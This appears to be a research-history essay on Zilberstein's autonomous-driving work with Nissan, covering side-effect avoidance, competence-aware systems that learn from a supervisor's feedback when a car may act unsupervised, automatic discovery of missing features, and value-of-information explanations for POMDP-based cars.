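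In the 2022 version of the experiment, on a map of 25 × 15 cells, the cars could give up 25% of their best performance. Trying all the available road changes eliminated the side effects once the person had seen ten sample drives. With only four candidate changes, the side effects decreased but didn't disappear. Learning from feedback failed because, according to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the state recorded the car's location but not potholes. The test therefore gave road changes an advantage from the start.

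The 2021 paper also includes a survey about self-driving cars, with 180 valid responses. About 88% of respondents would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes, and 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs. In slides for a talk that year, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian (2021) added that people were generally willing to accept a longer route to avoid the bumps, which supports the idea of slack. The survey is weaker evidence for changing the environment. Although 92.5% of respondents were willing to help in this way, the proposed change was a pothole sensor that limits the car's speed. This alters the car rather than the road, which few passengers could repair.

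### Nissan's part in the safety work

Nissan's role in the exception handlers is clear from the authorship, funding and prototype, but the idea of one process supervising another is older. Svegliato and colleagues present their system as an extension of research on when a program should stop computing and act, and UMass Amherst lists 1990s papers by Zilberstein on that subject.

There is no comparable evidence linking the side-effects work to Nissan. None of its authors was at Nissan, and the acknowledgements in the 2020 overview and in the 2021 and 2022 papers list only the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry research consortium. The 2022 paper takes slack from a 2015 paper by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, published a year before Wray's first summer at Nissan, and also cites it for the driving test. The 2022 paper's other test involves a robot pushing a box across a rug. Informal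 influence is possible, since Saisubramanian also published with Wray in 2019, but the documents establish only a shared interest in incomplete models and a habit of using cars as examples.

Two later papers had no Nissan authors. In 2021 Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Zilberstein gave a planner ethical constraints based on divine command theory, prima facie duties and virtue ethics, and tested them in driving simulations. *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2022), by Svegliato, Connor Basich, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, describes a system that runs a task process alongside separate processes for particular safety concerns, with a resolver to settle conflicts. The design resembles MODIA's components and executor, so the Nissan work may have influenced it, but it was tested on a simulated planetary rover.

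The 2020 overview of side effects cites one paper with Nissan co-authors as an example of learning from feedback. In that paper, Basich, Witwicki, Wray, Zilberstein and two colleagues used people's responses to teach a car when it needs human help.

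## Learning when the car may act without human help (2020 to 2024)

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) introduced the competence-aware system, a machine that learns from its supervisor when it may act alone. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), which a journal published in 2023, gave the fullest account. Connor Basich was at the University of Massachusetts, and Nissan's laboratory paid for part of the work.

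A competence-aware car plans from the start for several degrees of human help. This gives human help a larger role than it had in 2019, when the car called the driver only if no other exception handler applied.

### Choosing an action and a level together

Suppose a truck is parked in the car's lane on a narrow road. To pass it, the car has to enter the oncoming lane, but it can't see whether anyone is coming until it edges out. It can stop, edge out or go, and for each action it must also decide how much to involve the driver.

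The system combines three models. The domain model describes the driving task as an MDP with costs in place of rewards, so the best policy reaches the destination at the lowest expected total cost. The autonomy model lists the levels of autonomy and which ones the car may use for each action in each situation. For example, a legal rule might exclude unsupervised driving in a school zone. The feedback model predicts how the person will respond, where the car will end up if the person takes over, and the cost of that help to the person.

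The table shows the four levels, with the costs from a 2022 driving test.

| Level | What the person does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Carries out the action | 10 |
| Approved in advance | Accepts or rejects the action before the car starts it | 2, plus 3 for a rejection |
| Supervised | Watches and can override the car | 1, plus 10 for an override |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | 0 |

Basich and colleagues took the idea for these levels partly from the SAE scale, the car industry's standard classification of driving automation, and partly from their experience with a prototype car. Unlike an SAE level, which describes a whole driving system, each of these levels applies to one action in one situation, so the same car could edge forward unsupervised and then need supervision to go.

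The policy therefore returns an action and a level together. The state records the level that the car has just used, because a person who is already watching may respond differently from one who isn't. For a supervised action, the probability of reaching the next state s′ is

P(s′) = λ(none) T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) τ(s, a, s′),

where λ gives the probability of each response, T describes what happens if the car acts, and τ what happens if the person takes over. If the car gets past an obstacle 20% of the time by itself, the person always gets past, and the person takes over 60% of the time, the chance of getting past is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.68.

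The costs then determine the level of autonomy. If p is the probability of an override, supervised driving costs 1 + 10p and manual driving costs 10. Other costs being equal, supervision is cheaper whenever p is below 0.9. At p = 0.3, it costs 4. If the person rejects actions as often as they would override them, asking for approval costs 2 + 3p, plus another 10p if the car hands over control after a rejection. That total, 2 + 13p, is more than supervision at every value of p, so with these costs approval in advance is never the cheapest level. It is useful mainly as a cautious way to start.

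The system's competence for action a in state s is the autonomy level l with the lowest Q-value, q(s, (a, l)), which measures expected total cost given the person's true response probabilities. Level-optimality is the share of states in which the car uses that level.

Taken literally, this definition would count the car in the 2022 test as competent to do everything alone. It compares all the levels, and unsupervised driving adds no cost because nobody is there to override the car. Even if each attempt to overtake costs 1 and succeeds only one time in five, the average total cost is about 5, which is less than the cost of manual driving. The definition makes sense only if it compares the levels that the person would allow, which is how the simulations treat competence.

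### Asking before trying a new level

A car that has always driven under supervision has no data on what happens at other levels of autonomy. It has to try them to learn, but trying them at random could be dangerous. Under a rule that Basich and colleagues call gated exploration, the car considers only levels next to those it may already use, favors those it predicts will be efficient, and asks the person before adding one. For example, a car that needs supervision to overtake might find that its driver hardly ever overrides it in daylight, with a clear view and little traffic. It then asks to overtake unsupervised in those conditions, and continues to overtake under supervision if the driver refuses.

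If the car starts with only levels of autonomy that the person would allow, it will never use one that the person wouldn't. Basich and colleagues call this level-safety. It guarantees only permission, so the car can still crash at a permitted level.

They also proved that level-optimality converges to 100%. Each response is a sample from the person's response probabilities, so with enough responses the car's estimates approach the true probabilities, and the car can work out the best level. The theorem assumes that the person responds consistently, apart from some random error, and that the probabilities don't change. It also assumes that every situation keeps recurring and that the car can reach the best level through a series of levels the person would allow. The theorem doesn't bound the number of responses needed, so only experiments can show whether the car learns fast enough to be useful.

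Basich and colleagues accept that people's responses will change as they get to know the car, but expect them to settle as long as its abilities stay the same. However, each supervised action that the driver doesn't override lowers the predicted chance of an override. Zilberstein had warned in 2016 that drivers become less ready to take over as their cars do more. The car could therefore treat an inattentive driver's failure to override it as evidence that it can drive unsupervised. The 2010 and 2016 models both tracked the person's attention, but this one doesn't.

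### Only as competent as the supervisor believes

Basich and colleagues state that the system is only as competent as its supervisor believes it to be, because competence as they define it depends on the person's responses. If a nervous supervisor keeps overriding a capable car, the car's competence is low by this definition.

They have two good reasons for accepting this. A person may know about a danger that the sensors can't detect, such as black ice, and the car can stay within the resulting limit without any information about the reason for it. With this definition, engineers also don't have to choose an arbitrary score above which a car counts as competent.

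But a supervisor can also trust the car too much, and then a dangerous car counts as highly competent. This error is worse for safety, and the car can't discover it from feedback. When Basich and colleagues extend the method, they rule out the error by assuming that the supervisor understands the car well enough to stop any action it can't perform.

Other researchers have tried to have machines assess their own competence. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) proposed five indicators of a system's confidence in its own decisions: the expected outcome, the quality of the planning algorithm, the validity of the model and data, the fit with the user's intentions, and past experience. They worked out in detail how to compute the first two. A car could use such indicators before anyone had overridden it, but its predicted outcomes would be unreliable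 if its model were inaccurate.

Zilberstein has also worked on an approach that relies less on supervisors. In a 2021 paper with Sadegh Rabiee, Basich, Wray and Biswas, robots learned to predict where perception errors would make them fail. The tests included real robots, according to the abstract listed by UMass Amherst.

### Results with simulated people

In the 2020 driving test, the car had to pass an obstacle on a single-lane road. Before it entered the oncoming lane, it could act only with approval or leave the driving to the person. Once in that lane, where stopping to wait for an answer would be dangerous, it could act under supervision. The car reached almost 90% level-optimality with fewer than 60 feedback signals, most of them in the first 20 attempts. It had rarely or never visited the states where it fell short. By the end, it was passing the obstacle entirely unsupervised.

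Basich and colleagues also simulated a delivery robot on a campus. On its first trip, the robot asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. By trip 150 it carried out 87.5% of them unsupervised and left the other 12.5% to the person. The researchers mention a prototype car in the paper's introduction, but all their reported results are simulated, and they left tests with people for later.

The 2022 tests included a map of Amherst, with pedestrians, blocked views and up to four other vehicles at each intersection. The car drove random routes with one of four simulated supervisors. Three followed fixed rules 80%, 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, and otherwise responded at random. The fourth started at 60% and improved by 10 percentage points with each route. With all four, the car achieved 100% level-optimality in the states it could reach.

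Learning took about twice as many responses with the supervisor who was 80% consistent, possibly in part because of the costs. When the rules call for an override, this supervisor overrides the car 90% of the time, because half of the random responses are also overrides. At exactly that rate, supervised and manual driving cost the same, which gives the car little basis for choosing between them.

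On one fixed route, the car needed fewer than 40 responses to do clearly better than a car that always drove under supervision. It also changed its routes to avoid places where it would need a lot of help, including downtown Amherst and the university campus. In a new version of the obstacle test, it needed slightly more than 100 responses to reach 100% level-optimality in the reachable states, partly because the team had made permission harder to get.

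These results show that the learning works when its assumptions hold, but the tests were narrower than the four levels suggest. Under the supervisors' rules, the right level was always either manual or unsupervised, so the car never had to learn that lasting supervision was best. The program also simulated the permission, allowing unsupervised driving whenever the likelihood of an override was below 15% in Amherst, or 5% in the obstacle test. The definition of competence was meant to avoid arbitrary thresholds like these, and a real driver wouldn't know the number. The baseline was also easy to beat, since a car that always drives under supervision is penalized for it even where nobody would ever intervene. A car with a few sensible fixed rules would have been a stronger baseline.

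### What two safety drivers taught the team

Basich and colleagues also analysed overrides by two safety drivers in a real prototype. The car either drove under supervision or left control to the driver. An override occurred when the driver braked or accelerated while the car was driving. The team compared three types of override with 11 features in the car's model.

Most of the correlations were weak, and they differed between the drivers. One feature had a correlation of 0.29 with one type of override for the first driver and −0.04 for the second. Basich and colleagues wrote that no correlation was stronger than 0.4 in either direction, although their table contains −0.41 and −0.55 for the second driver.

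Basich and colleagues concluded that no single feedback model suits everyone and that people respond to features missing from the car's model. Two drivers are enough to show that people differ. The evidence for missing features is weaker, because a driver who takes over only when it is both raining and dark may produce weak correlations with rain and with darkness even if the model includes both. They also don't report the number of overrides.

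Their explanation is still plausible. When a car is waiting safely behind a parked truck, its driver may take over because other drivers are queuing behind. The queue doesn't affect whether the car can pass the truck, so an engineer would have little reason to include it in the model.

This is the clearest documented case of the industrial setting changing Zilberstein's research. Basich and colleagues present their method for adding missing features as a response to the prototype tests, but the idea may be older. The first 2020 paper already described a robot that can push doors open but can't pull them. The robot's model doesn't distinguish the two kinds of door, so correct human feedback looks random. The paper also listed the search for missing features as future work. However, the team already had a prototype by then, so the dates don't show whether the idea or the tests came first. The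 tests did at least give the team evidence from real drivers of a problem it had illustrated with an imaginary robot.

### Adding the missing features

Suppose the supervisor overrides the car half the time when it waits behind the truck. Waiting under supervision then costs 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 on average. Now suppose the supervisor always overrides the car if there is a vehicle behind it and never does otherwise. Once the model includes whether there is a vehicle behind, the car can hand over control when there is one, at a cost of 10, and wait unsupervised when there isn't, at no cost. If each case occurs half the time, the average cost falls to 5, and the supervisor never has to override the car.

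*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to find such features automatically. The car keeps a list of features it can sense but doesn't use for planning. It looks for a situation in which it has received plenty of feedback but still can't predict any response with confidence. It then picks out unused features that correlate with the responses, trains a new prediction model with each candidate, and tests these models on feedback it had set aside. If the best candidate improves the predictions enough, the car adds it to its planning model and plans again. Using every feature from the start would make planning too slow, since each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states.

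The first test used the simulated delivery robot. The researchers deliberately matched the doors' colors to their sizes in one building, although only size affected the person's feedback. The method added only features that the person used. With random deliveries, the robot reached nearly 100% level-optimality, while a robot with a fixed model barely improved. When the robot repeated a single delivery, the method found no missing feature for crosswalks, because the robot used only one crosswalk and had no others to compare it with.

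The 2022 driving tests used three types of supervisor. A cautious one took over in snow or on rainy nights, a conscientious one when the car was holding up traffic, and a rushed one when the car waited too long. All three responded to features that the car tracked but didn't use in planning. In the obstacle test, the car with the new method reached 100% or nearly 100% level-optimality in the states it visited, after fewer than 50 responses from any of the three. The car with a fixed model learned to leave the driving to the person in many situations that it could have handled. In Amherst, where the team tried only the cautious and conscientious supervisors, the new method also needed far less feedback.

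In these tests, the car's list of features always included the right ones. A real driver may react to a nervous passenger or a strange noise, and the method can't add a feature that the car doesn't sense. The method also treats impatience as a limit on competence. With the conscientious supervisor, the car counts as less competent when a queue forms behind it, even though it drives as well as before.

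### Hidden road users, and why a car waits

Competence-aware systems don't yet work with POMDPs, the kind of model that the 2017 method uses at intersections. Suppose the car assigns a probability of 0.3 to a hidden vehicle, edges forward, and gets overridden. The supervisor may have seen a vehicle coming, or may dislike edging out at any blind corner. The car can't determine which state it was in, so it can't match the feedback to a state. It is also unclear how to define competence for a belief, which is a probability distribution over states, since the best level of autonomy may differ between those states. The obstacle tests avoided this problem by treating "unknown" as one of the positions of the oncoming vehicle. Basich and colleagues left a proper extension to POMDPs for future work.

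Zilberstein and the Nissan laboratory returned to POMDPs to study whether a car acts to make progress or to get information. *Explaining the Behavior of POMDP-based Agents Through the Impact of Counterfactual Information* (Mahmud, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) compares the car's behavior with what it would do in a "mirror" world, where it can see some hidden features perfectly for a set number of steps.

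Their first measure, the value of information, is the expected reward that the car would gain from seeing those features. In the parked van example, the best choice was to wait for a sensor reading, which was worth 2.3 points. A car that could see behind the van would go when the road was clear and give up otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. The value of the information is therefore 7 − 2.3 = 4.7 points. If several features are hidden, the method divides the total among them with Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages what each feature adds over every order in which they could be revealed. For example, if seeing lane A alone is worth 1, lane B alone 2, and both together 5, then lane A adds 1 when revealed first and 3 when revealed second, so it gets the average, 2. Lane B gets the remaining 3.

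The influence of information measures how much less likely the observed behavior becomes once the car has the information. If the probability of waiting falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when the car can see behind the van, the influence is log₂(0.8 / 0.1) = 3 bits. This suggests the car was waiting to find out more. If the probability hardly changes, the car probably had another reason to wait.

The number of steps also matters. In an intersection example from Mahmud and colleagues, a car that can see the traffic for one step makes a quick right turn. It risks entering the intersection to go straight, the more efficient route, only if it will keep seeing the traffic for several steps. Explanations based on a single moment would miss this.

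The experiments included a case study of a real autonomous vehicle. The patent document *Vehicle decision making using sequential information probing* (Justia) describes displaying the value of information inside a vehicle and using the results to update how the vehicle makes decisions. Passengers may find explanations in words easier to follow than numbers. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) independently combined language models with simulations of what would have happened otherwise, and improved the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% over the comparison methods.
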